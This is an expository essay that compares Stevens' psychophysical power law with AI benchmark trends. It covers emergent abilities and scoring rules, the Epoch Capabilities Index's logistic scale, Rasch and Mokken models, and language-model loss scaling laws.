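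Staddon (1978), in *Theory of Behavioral Power Functions*, gives a more general version. Let $x$ be the stimulus, $y$ the response and $z$ the sensation, and suppose that the same unknown function $f$ relates small changes in sensation to percentage changes in both:

$$\frac{dx}{x} = a_1 f(z)\,dz, \qquad \frac{dy}{y} = a_2 f(z)\,dz.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes $f$ and leaves $dy/y = (a_2/a_1)\,dx/x$, whose solution is $y = q\,x^{a_2/a_1}$. The power law therefore holds for any $f$, even though the relation between stimulus and sensation depends on $f$. Sensation is a logarithm of the stimulus if $f(z) = 1$ and a power of the stimulus if $f(z) = 1/z$. Staddon credits Phillips with a 1964 proof that no two-step model of this kind can determine the relation between stimulus and sensation from the power law alone.

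This is Chang's problem of nomic measurement again, with sensation in place of temperature. A curve relating training compute to benchmark scores also combines how compute affects what a model can do with how the test converts that into a score.

### Matching one sense against another

Stevens had an answer to the suspicion that his law was a quirk of the way people use numbers. In *cross-modality matching*, people adjust one stimulus until it feels as strong as another of a different kind, for example making a line as long as a tone is loud. If both sensations follow power laws with exponents $n_1$ and $n_2$, matched stimuli should satisfy

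$$I_1^{\,n_1} = I_2^{\,n_2}, \qquad I_2 = I_1^{\,n_1/n_2},$$

apart from a constant. The ratings therefore predict the matches, which involve no numbers at all. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, reports that this worked for many pairs of senses. Apparent length has an exponent of about 1, so the length that people match to a tone should grow with an exponent of about 0.6, and the length they match to a light with about 0.33. Stevens and Guirao found about 0.7 and 0.3.

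These were real predictions and they could have failed. But Fechner's account makes the same ones. If both sensations are logarithmic, a match means

$$a_1\log I_1 = a_2\log I_2, \qquad I_2 = I_1^{\,a_1/a_2}.$$

On this account, the rating exponents are $n_1 = a_1b$ and $n_2 = a_2b$, so $b$ cancels and $n_1/n_2 = a_1/a_2$. The predicted exponent is therefore the same as before for every pair of senses.

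If brightness followed a logarithmic function and loudness a power function, matching them wouldn't produce a power law, so the senses seem to share one form. The matches don't determine which form that is. They don't determine the exponents either, because doubling every exponent leaves all the ratios, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. Marks, following David Krantz, gets absolute values by setting the exponent for length to 1, which is a sensible choice but not one the matches require.

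### How much the exponents move

Different ways of measuring the exponent for loudness give different values, though they should give similar ones if the exponent were a property of hearing. In the results Marks compiled, experiments that asked for ratios or magnitudes gave exponents from 0.37 to 0.85 (median 0.54). Experiments that asked people to judge intervals, for instance by sorting tones into equally spaced categories, gave exponents from 0.13 to 0.58 (median 0.27). *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (Mertens, Mertens and Lerche, 2021) cites Marks for a range of 0.24 to 0.85, which mixes the two kinds of experiment.

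If sound pressure increases a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.54 implies that the sound becomes 42 times as loud, while an exponent of 0.27 implies 6.5 times. The exponents from the ratio and magnitude experiments alone imply increases in loudness from about 13 times to about 350 times.

Stevens knew that category ratings disagreed with magnitude estimates. When he plotted one against the other for nine sensations of the "how much" kind, he got curves, where agreement would have produced straight lines. He concluded that people make a systematic error when they try to space categories equally. He may be right, but he was judging the category ratings by the magnitude scale. Marks proposed instead that people have two valid scales, one for how strong a sensation is and one for how different two sensations are. For example, someone may rate the loudness of three tones as 1, 2 and 3 and still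 find that the second sounds more like the third than like the first.

Exponents also depend on the range of stimuli, with wider ranges giving smaller exponents. Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, cite a 1968 review by E. C. Poulton, who attributed about a third of the variance in Stevens's table of exponents to the range of stimuli in each experiment. To see how this could happen, suppose people always used a tenfold range of numbers, whatever they were rating. Their exponent would be 1/3 for lights that differ by a factor of 1,000, but 1 for lights that differ by a factor of 10. Real people aren't this rigid, but the effect goes in the same direction.

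Bernasconi and Seri also describe a location effect, in which the exponent tends to be larger when the reference stimulus is in the middle of the range. Marks notes that exponents are larger when people adjust a stimulus to match a given number than when they assign a number to a given stimulus. People's eyes and ears presumably don't change between these procedures, so the likelier cause is how people report what they perceive.

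### Good averages from crooked individuals

Stevens mostly averaged ratings over people, which makes the power law seem to fit better than it does for individuals. Bernasconi and Seri reanalysed a 1974 experiment by David Green and Duncan Luce in which six listeners rated twenty tones. On logarithmic axes, a perfect power law would give a correlation of 1 between stimulus and rating. The listeners' individual correlations ranged from 0.981 to 0.997, while the correlation for their averaged ratings was 0.998.

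Averaging can make a curve straighter by reducing random error and by cancelling out bends in opposite directions. If one person's curve bends up and another's bends down by the same amount, their average is a straight line that describes neither person. Pradhan and Hoffman tested six people in 1963 and found that the group's curve was straighter than that of every individual who departed significantly from the law. They concluded that the power function was an artifact of grouping.

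Other researchers have found good fits for individuals, so this evidence is mixed. But even a correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for a power law than it seems, because a power function has two adjustable constants and will come close to almost any steadily rising curve over a moderate range. The data that Bernasconi and Seri examined bend visibly near the reference stimulus, despite correlations that high.

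Even among individuals who follow the law, the exponent varies. In one brightness experiment by Marks and J. C. Stevens, every participant's ratings were consistent with a power law, but the exponents ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. The average was 0.33, the textbook value.

### Do people judge ratios at all?

Magnitude estimation assumes that people can judge ratios and express them in numbers, but Mertens and colleagues suspected that many can't. If the reference stimulus is rated 10, weaker stimuli have to fit between 0 and 10, while ratings for stronger ones have no upper limit. Someone who thinks in differences rather than ratios will use the whole range below 10 but hesitate to go far above it.

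Their first study had 20 people rate the brightness of eight grey rectangles on a screen, with luminances from a tenth to ten times that of a reference. In one condition, brighter rectangles got higher numbers. In the other, the scale was reversed, so a rectangle that looked twice as bright as the reference should get 5. The two sets of ratings should have agreed after conversion, but on the reversed scale people gave more extreme ratings to the brightest rectangles and less extreme ones to the darkest.

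In the second study, 34 people used either the standard method or a new one. The new method asked whether the rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference, and then by how much, using only numbers of at least 10. A power law fitted the standard method's ratings much better than a straight line did, but a straight line was the better fit for the new method's ratings of the same rectangles. The estimated exponents were 0.44 and 0.55, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the change in the best-fitting curve is the stronger finding. Asking the brighter-or-darker question before the standard method made no difference.

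A third study, of 36 people rating the redness of colours, casts less doubt on Stevens' law. The new method lowered the exponent from 1.99 to 1.73, but a power law fit better than a straight line under both methods. The average rating of the palest red was about 0.14 by the standard method and 3.8 by the new one. That gap is probably exaggerated, because Mertens and colleagues replaced ratings of zero with 0.001 before taking logarithms, and a few such values greatly lower an average.

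Earlier work suggests the same. Michael Birnbaum argued that people told to judge ratios can't make sense of the task and compute differences instead. Staddon cites a 1976 experiment by Schneider and colleagues that was designed to make people judge loudness ratios but found that they judged loudness differences.

### Training people to use an exponent

If the reporting step causes much of the variation, teaching everyone the same way of reporting should reduce it. In 1981, King and Lockhead used feedback to teach people different scales for loudness. Robert West, Lawrence Ward and Rahul Khosla developed the idea into *constrained scaling*, published in 2000. People hear a 1,000 Hz tone, rate its loudness and then see the "correct" number, given by a formula with an exponent of 0.60. Once they have learned the scale, they rate new stimuli without feedback. Between these ratings, they still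 rate the original tone with feedback, to keep them from drifting away from the scale.

Ward and colleagues compared nine such experiments from four laboratories in Canada and Japan. Among 39 average exponents from conventional experiments with the same kind of tone, the highest was 3.1 times the lowest. With constrained scaling, the highest was only 1.1 times the lowest in the first round after training. This isn't a very demanding test, because the feedback pushes everyone towards the same answer. But the ratio was still only about 1.2 for tones of 500 Hz and 5,000 Hz, which people rated without feedback. Results for very low tones, at 65 Hz, were less consistent. Their exponents averaged 0.92 in the new experiments and about 0.7 in the earlier ones, and Ward and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

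After people learn a scale with one exponent, their ratings of other things can still follow different exponents. People who had learned the 0.60 scale for loudness gave exponents near 0.3 for brightness, in line with Stevens's finding that the brightness exponent is about half the loudness one. When people used the scale to rate how happy they would be to win various sums in a lottery, their exponents ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. The person with the highest exponent would need about six times the money to be twice as happy, and the person with the lowest would need about 100,000 times.

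West and colleagues trained people on scales with different exponents. Those trained on 0.30 gave the low tones higher exponents than the 1,000 Hz tone, as others did, and the ratio between the two exponents was about 0.7 after training on either 0.30 or 0.60. People trained on 0.90 only reached 0.75, however, and the ratio rose to 0.92. At least for the two lower training exponents, the ratio seems to reflect hearing, while the exponent itself seems to be a convention about numbers. Ward and colleagues similarly aim to adopt standard exponents that everyone can replicate, rather than to discover the "true" ones.

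### Testable axioms

Stevens never set out what people's judgments would have to be like for his method to work. Louis Narens did so in 1996, and Luce later built a wider theory that leads to similar conditions. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to adjust a light until it looks $p$ times as bright as a standard. Two of the conditions are:

- *Commutativity:* doubling the brightness and then tripling the result should lead to the same light as tripling first and then doubling.
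- *Multiplicativity:* both routes should lead to the light that the person chooses when asked for "six times as bright".

Stevens's interpretation requires both. According to Bernasconi and Seri, many experiments have supported commutativity. Multiplicativity has failed wherever researchers have tested it, including for loudness, brightness, duration and the size of circles. This is consistent with a model in which

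$$\frac{\psi(d_1)}{\psi(d_2)} = W(p),$$

where $d_2$ is the standard, $d_1$ is the stimulus the person chooses, $\psi$ is the sensation and $W$ is a distortion of the number. For example, "twice" might mean 1.6 times the sensation, "three times" 2.2 times and "six times" 3 times. The order of doubling and tripling then makes no difference, but the result is 3.52 times the sensation instead of 3.

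So people's responses are orderly, but the numbers they give can't be taken literally. Bernasconi and Seri conclude that magnitude methods produce ratio-scale measures if one allows for the distortion, which is a considerable improvement on taking the numbers at face value. The equation still leaves the exponent open, because squaring both sides gives another $\psi$ and another $W$ that fit the same choices. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference and also leaves the fit unchanged, so choosing between these versions requires something other than fit.

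### Evidence from outside the ratings

In Luce's theory, some of the missing information comes from how sounds in the two ears combine, and Marks describes an experiment of this type. In 1972 Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt played tones of different strengths to each ear and asked only which of two such combinations was louder. The answers passed the tests of conjoint measurement for simple addition, and the resulting loudness scale was a power function with an exponent of about 0.5. This is close to the median of 0.54 from ratio and magnitude experiments, even though the listeners gave no ratings.

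This is the best evidence for Stevens's version, but it depends on treating total loudness as the sum of the loudness in each ear. W. R. Garner's loudness scale, based mainly on dividing ranges of loudness into equal steps, had an exponent of 0.26. He found that total loudness on this scale was the square root of the sum of the squares from the two ears. Garner's scale is roughly the square root of Stevens's, so the two rules describe nearly the same behaviour. Simple addition is neater, and a theory of hearing might give a reason to prefer it.

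Brightness also has independent support. A light looks brightest shortly after it comes on, and stronger lights reach this peak sooner. In 1973 Mansfield had people adjust the duration of a flash until it looked as bright as possible. The speed of the response (one divided by the time to the peak) grew as the cube root of luminance. Marks describes a model of the visual system in which brightness also grows as the cube root of luminance, which matches Stevens's exponent of 0.33. If the model is right, brightness is a power function of luminance and not a logarithm, but this conclusion depends on the model and the timing data as well as on the power law in the ratings.

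### What the power law established

Stevens's law accurately summarizes average ratings over wide ranges, and it predicts which stimuli of different kinds people will judge equally strong. Engineers have used it to calculate from physical measurements how loud a complex noise will seem. These uses don't depend on whether sensation is a power function or a logarithm, because both versions predict the same ratings and matches.

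The comparison between the law's exponents has held up better than the exponents themselves. The exponent for loudness as a function of sound pressure is about twice the exponent for brightness as a function of luminance, even when people learn a common scale for their answers. The law didn't establish that the exponent for brightness is 0.33 on any scale other than the one people use in a standard experiment, or that a light rated 20 produces twice the sensation of a light rated 10.

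## Checking whether the trend's shape survives a change of scale

Stevens' ratings fit two different scales of sensation equally well, so his smooth curve couldn't settle how sensation grows. A trend in AI scores may have the same weakness, and four steps will show whether it does:

1. List what the scoring method fixed in advance, such as a ceiling of 100%, a rule against partial credit or an assumed curve between ability and score.
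2. Redraw the trend on other scales that keep the systems in the same order.
3. Refit the trend on each of them.
4. Keep the claims that hold on every scale. Any other claim needs an independent reason to prefer one scale.

Part of the result follows from mathematics alone. The table below assumes that the rescaling is continuous and that higher scores always stay higher.

| Claim about the trend | Does it hold on every such scale? |
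|---|---|
| System B is ahead of system A | Yes |
| Scores were flat and then began to rise | Yes |
| No system scored between two values | Yes, though the size of the gap changes |
| The trend is a straight line or an exponential | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
| The rise is steep | No |

Any trend that keeps rising is a straight line on some scale. For example, we could replace each score with the date when the best system first reached it. The best score would then rise by exactly one year every year, however unevenly the original scores rose.

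### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known dispute about scale in AI concerns sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then scores jumped. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

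In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule could produce such jumps. Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, its chance of getting an $L$-token answer right is

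$$S = p^{L}.$$

For a 20-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while the slightly smaller increase from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. In this simple case, exact match is per-token accuracy raised to the twentieth power, a monotone rescaling that can be undone by taking the twentieth root. The expected exact-match score therefore rises whenever per-token accuracy does, but measured scores can still look flat if the test is small. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the expected score is 0.08%, so the score on a 100-question test will usually be zero.

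Real errors aren't independent, so Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the longer answers showed a jump. When they rescored the same answers by counting the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

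They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claims of emergence. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there. One was exact match, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full marks if the model put its highest probability on the right option and zero otherwise. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

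Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump on purpose. They trained networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this effect. A hidden score $z = a\log s + b$ can rise steadily with scale $s$, while a test that records only whether $z$ exceeds a threshold jumps from 0 to 1.

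Changing how each question is marked can also change the order of the models. Suppose model A has a per-token accuracy of 0.99 on one question and 0.60 on another, while model B has 0.85 on both. B has the higher average per-token accuracy (0.85 against about 0.80), but with 20-token answers, A has the higher average exact-match score (0.41 against 0.04). The order can change because each question is rescaled before averaging, whereas rescaling a finished average keeps the order the same.

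### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. They still considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation at best, because it didn't explain why jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

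Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that counting token corrections is an odd way to mark arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, its answer may be only one token from correct but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues' chart for the larger test uses a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks unremarkable.

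Both charts are accurate. The share of correct sums is the right score for someone who needs correct sums, and on that scale the jump is real. A score that registers partial progress is better for forecasting how the next model will perform. Being useful for either purpose doesn't show that a scale measures arithmetic ability in equal steps.

Some of the evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is weaker than it looks. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation and gives partial credit. But Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

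Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present a better challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of three sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, all three sizes scored at chance until their text-prediction loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, they also plotted a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the flat stretch remained.

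The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues explain why this can mislead. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

A model that makes confident wrong guesses gets a Brier score worse than 0.75, and it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. So a smoothly improving Brier score, like LaMDA's, doesn't have to mean smoothly growing knowledge.

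In Du and colleagues' experiment, performance stayed flat up to a threshold, then climbed gradually rather than jumping suddenly to a high level. No monotone rescaling of the scores can remove the corner in the curve where the flat stretch ends.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different cause of sudden leaps. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their curve leaps when one model comes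 from the failing group and the next largest comes from the successful one.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. They also reset the final layers of a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times, retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and again found two groups. Rescaling a score can shrink the gap between two groups, but it can't move any models into the gap. In networks of a fixed width, one change was abrupt even across seeds. The successful group appeared as soon as the networks had three layers, well before the typical network succeeded.

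Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models, which found the classic sharp transition on none of its twelve benchmarks. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text, and sharp transitions with model size remained even in the loss. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it was still unclear which ones reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

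Averaging can also make a trend look smooth when its parts are not. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a model's overall loss into losses on individual examples and finds many abrupt improvements that are not visible in the average. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) does the same for individual tokens and finds that the loss on a token tends to fall in one concentrated step, whose timing in training varies widely between tokens. Averaging these steps gives a smooth curve, much as averaging over people straightened Stevens' curves. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that any single quantity inside the model grows smoothly.

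### How the ECI turns scores into intervals

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on one scoring rule by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability of a model that scores 50% on it. The slope $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's discrimination. It measures how steeply the score rises with capability, and it tends to be lower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The link function $\sigma$ is here the logistic curve.

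A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models and benchmarks link them. These links matter because the 1,324 scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks.

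The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If the equation is right, the result is an interval scale.

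The link function sets the relative sizes of those intervals. With a logistic curve, on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a score of 27% corresponds to a capability of −1, 50% to 0 and 88% to 2. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Other curves give different sizes. The next table compares the sizes of two steps with that of the step from 50% to 60%.

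| Link function | 70% to 80% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Lopsided curve, $1-\exp(-e^{x})$ | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ho and colleagues tried the last of these and found that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. Yet the two curves give sizes for a step near the ceiling that differ by a factor of almost five. The choice of curve should affect the whole index less, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is often near the middle of another.

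A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Take any increasing function $g$ and define a new capability $C' = g(C)$. Writing $g^{-1}$ for the function that undoes $g$, we get

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(g^{-1}(C'_m) - D_b)\big).$$

This predicts the same scores, so no benchmark result can favour $C$ over $C'$. The only difference is that the benchmarks' curves no longer all have the same shape when plotted against $C'$. Unless we assume a common shape, the scores determine the capability scale only up to a monotone rescaling.

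Suppose we double all distances above a capability of 2, which lies between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97) and GPT-4.5 (2.09). The curve for a benchmark taken only by models above 2 stays logistic with half the slope, and the curve for one taken only by models below 2 doesn't change. We can detect the difference only with benchmarks taken by models on both sides, and only if we know that their curves are quite precisely logistic. But many benchmarks have a floor from guessing and a ceiling from errors in the answer key, which the ECI's equation leaves out.

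On the doubled scale, progress beyond 2 is twice as fast as on the original scale, and the benchmarks that measure it discriminate half as finely. The ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024 depends on a choice between accounts like these, and the common-shape assumption determines that choice.

### Rasch and Mokken models

A *Rasch model* gives intervals a clearer meaning by assuming that all tasks have the same slope. If $\theta$ is a system's ability and $b$ is a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

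$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

If two systems are one unit apart, the stronger one has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every task, easy or hard. On the ECI, by contrast, the ratio depends on the benchmark's slope. One unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with slope 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with slope 2.

A Rasch version of the ECI would have to use only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. It would also help to have results for individual questions, which Ho and colleagues didn't use because many benchmarks don't publish them. Even if the model fit perfectly, we would still have to choose between $\theta$ and $e^{\theta}$, as Luce and Narens described, because $e^{\theta}$ represents the same results as ratios instead of differences. And the unit would still refer to the odds of answering these questions correctly, which may not grow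 in step with mathematical or programming capability.

A *Mokken model* makes the much weaker assumption that the chance of success on each task doesn't fall as ability rises. The curve can otherwise have any shape, and a different one for each task. A stricter version also requires the tasks to keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. Far more data will satisfy these conditions, but the model gives only a ranking by ability. That ranking can support the claim that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4, but it can't show whether progress sped up between them.

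Stronger claims about intervals require stronger assumptions, which fewer of the available benchmarks meet. The ECI's equation is a compromise between the Rasch and Mokken models. It drops the Rasch model's requirement that all slopes be equal but keeps its logistic curve, which a Mokken model doesn't assume. This is reasonable for combining incomplete data, but it makes the intervals depend on a curve that Ho and colleagues chose partly for simplicity.

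### Epoch's case for a linear index

Ho and colleagues have reasons for their scale. They assume that a benchmark score rises roughly in proportion to capability, except when the benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and they use the logistic curve to smooth the corners where this line meets the lowest and highest possible scores. Scores also follow sigmoids in time and in the logarithm of compute, which makes a logistic link the natural choice if capability grows steadily in both. But this last argument assumes that capability grows steadily, so it can't also show that it does.

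The near-straight rise over time is better evidence, because the fit uses no dates and the rise persists when the benchmarks change. Ho and colleagues refit the model 100 times, dropping a random subset of the benchmarks each time, and the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. Each refit used the same logistic link, so the exercise doesn't test whether the trend depends on the choice of scale.

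Ho and colleagues also compare the ECI with METR's time horizons. A straight line relates the ECI to the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, whereas the median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This suggests that combining benchmarks gives a better measure of whatever they share with METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is the right scale for capability. On the ECI's scale, o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it is only 15% of the way if we convert the three scores into time horizons with their formula.

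## Tracing the link from text-prediction loss to task scores

Text-prediction loss follows smoother curves than any benchmark score, and measuring it doesn't require assuming a latent ability or a link function. If task scores depend on loss in some fixed way, they might follow smooth trends too. Whether they do depends on a series of calculations that connect loss to scores, and some of these steps are much less reliable than others.

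### Why loss behaves so well

To measure loss, researchers give a model text that it didn't see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is

$$\ell = -\log p.$$

A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers report the average loss over all tokens in the test text.

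This average is smooth partly by design. Loss gives partial credit for every token, unlike all-or-nothing exact-match scoring, and is averaged over a test text that can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. Training also reduces loss directly, whereas benchmark scores improve as a side effect.

We don't need a smooth trend to show that loss measures something real. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it, and a fall of 0.1 always multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token by about 1.1. In this respect, loss is more like the number of components on a chip than a latent ability.

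Text-prediction loss is a narrow measure, though. Kearns points out that the original scaling laws concerned prediction of held-out text from the same source as the training text, not reasoning or programming. Loss also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so two developers' losses may not be comparable.

### The loss laws of 2020 and 2022

The best-known early laws come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found

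$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $C$ the compute, and the other symbols are constants. Each law holds when the other quantities aren't holding the model back. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cuts the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without reference to its individual molecules.

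These formulas set no minimum loss, so they imply that loss can approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and calculated that their laws would contradict each other at roughly $10^{24}$ operations and a loss of about 1.7. They suggested that this loss might be near the true unpredictability of language. They thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher with about two-thirds of that compute.

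Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term, the *irreducible loss*, stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. The second is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. To test the formula, they trained Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but spent it on a smaller model and more text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

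| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The loss formula predicts that Chinchilla will give the typical correct token only about 6% more probability than Gopher does. Yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on the MMLU exam questions. A good formula for loss is therefore not enough to predict exam scores.

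### How later work revised the laws

The 2020 and 2022 laws conflicted on how to use extra compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the conflict to details of method. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and counting the compute used by a network's last layer gave an exponent of 0.70. Correcting the warm-up, an early phase of training in which step sizes gradually increase, lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.50.

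Hoffmann and colleagues' reported precision also failed to replicate. One of their methods put this exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found an uncertainty range about 50 times wider and calculated that a range as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting software had stopped too early, so its estimates had barely moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published chart and confirmed the wider range, but the central result of roughly equal scaling still held.

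Even the form of the equation could be improved. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula described all their data well but predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute. Another formula, which treats training as a noisy descent into a valley, predicted better in their own experiments, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the models used to fit it.

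The smooth curve also depends on tuning the models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen combinations of settings, such as the size of each training step. When they kept the best of 4 combinations at each network size, no scaling law was visible, so someone who tunes carelessly might conclude that none exists. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

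Their estimates of the irreducible loss varied wildly from sample to sample, which matters because the power law applies only to the loss above that floor. Suppose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. If the floor is 1.69, the model has eliminated about a third of its avoidable loss, and if the floor is 1.80, it has eliminated half. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two network designs. One design stayed ahead at every scale if they assumed the same floor for both, but the other eventually overtook it if they allowed each its own floor.

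Loss is still a useful measurement, because researchers can measure it directly and a power law above a floor describes it well near the data. But that law's exponents depend on method, and its floor is hard to estimate. Since it is the most regular law in the field, nobody should expect laws about task scores to be more reliable.

### From a falling loss to a right answer

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the test software usually reads the probability the model gives each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke this procedure into steps to find where predictability disappears.

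They started with the loss on the right answer to a single question, $\ell$. The remaining steps are

$$p_{\text{right}} = e^{-\ell}, \qquad s = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\text{sum of } p \text{ over all the options}}, \qquad \text{mark} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the right option has the highest } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The share $s$ is needed because the model also gives probability to continuations that aren't among the options.

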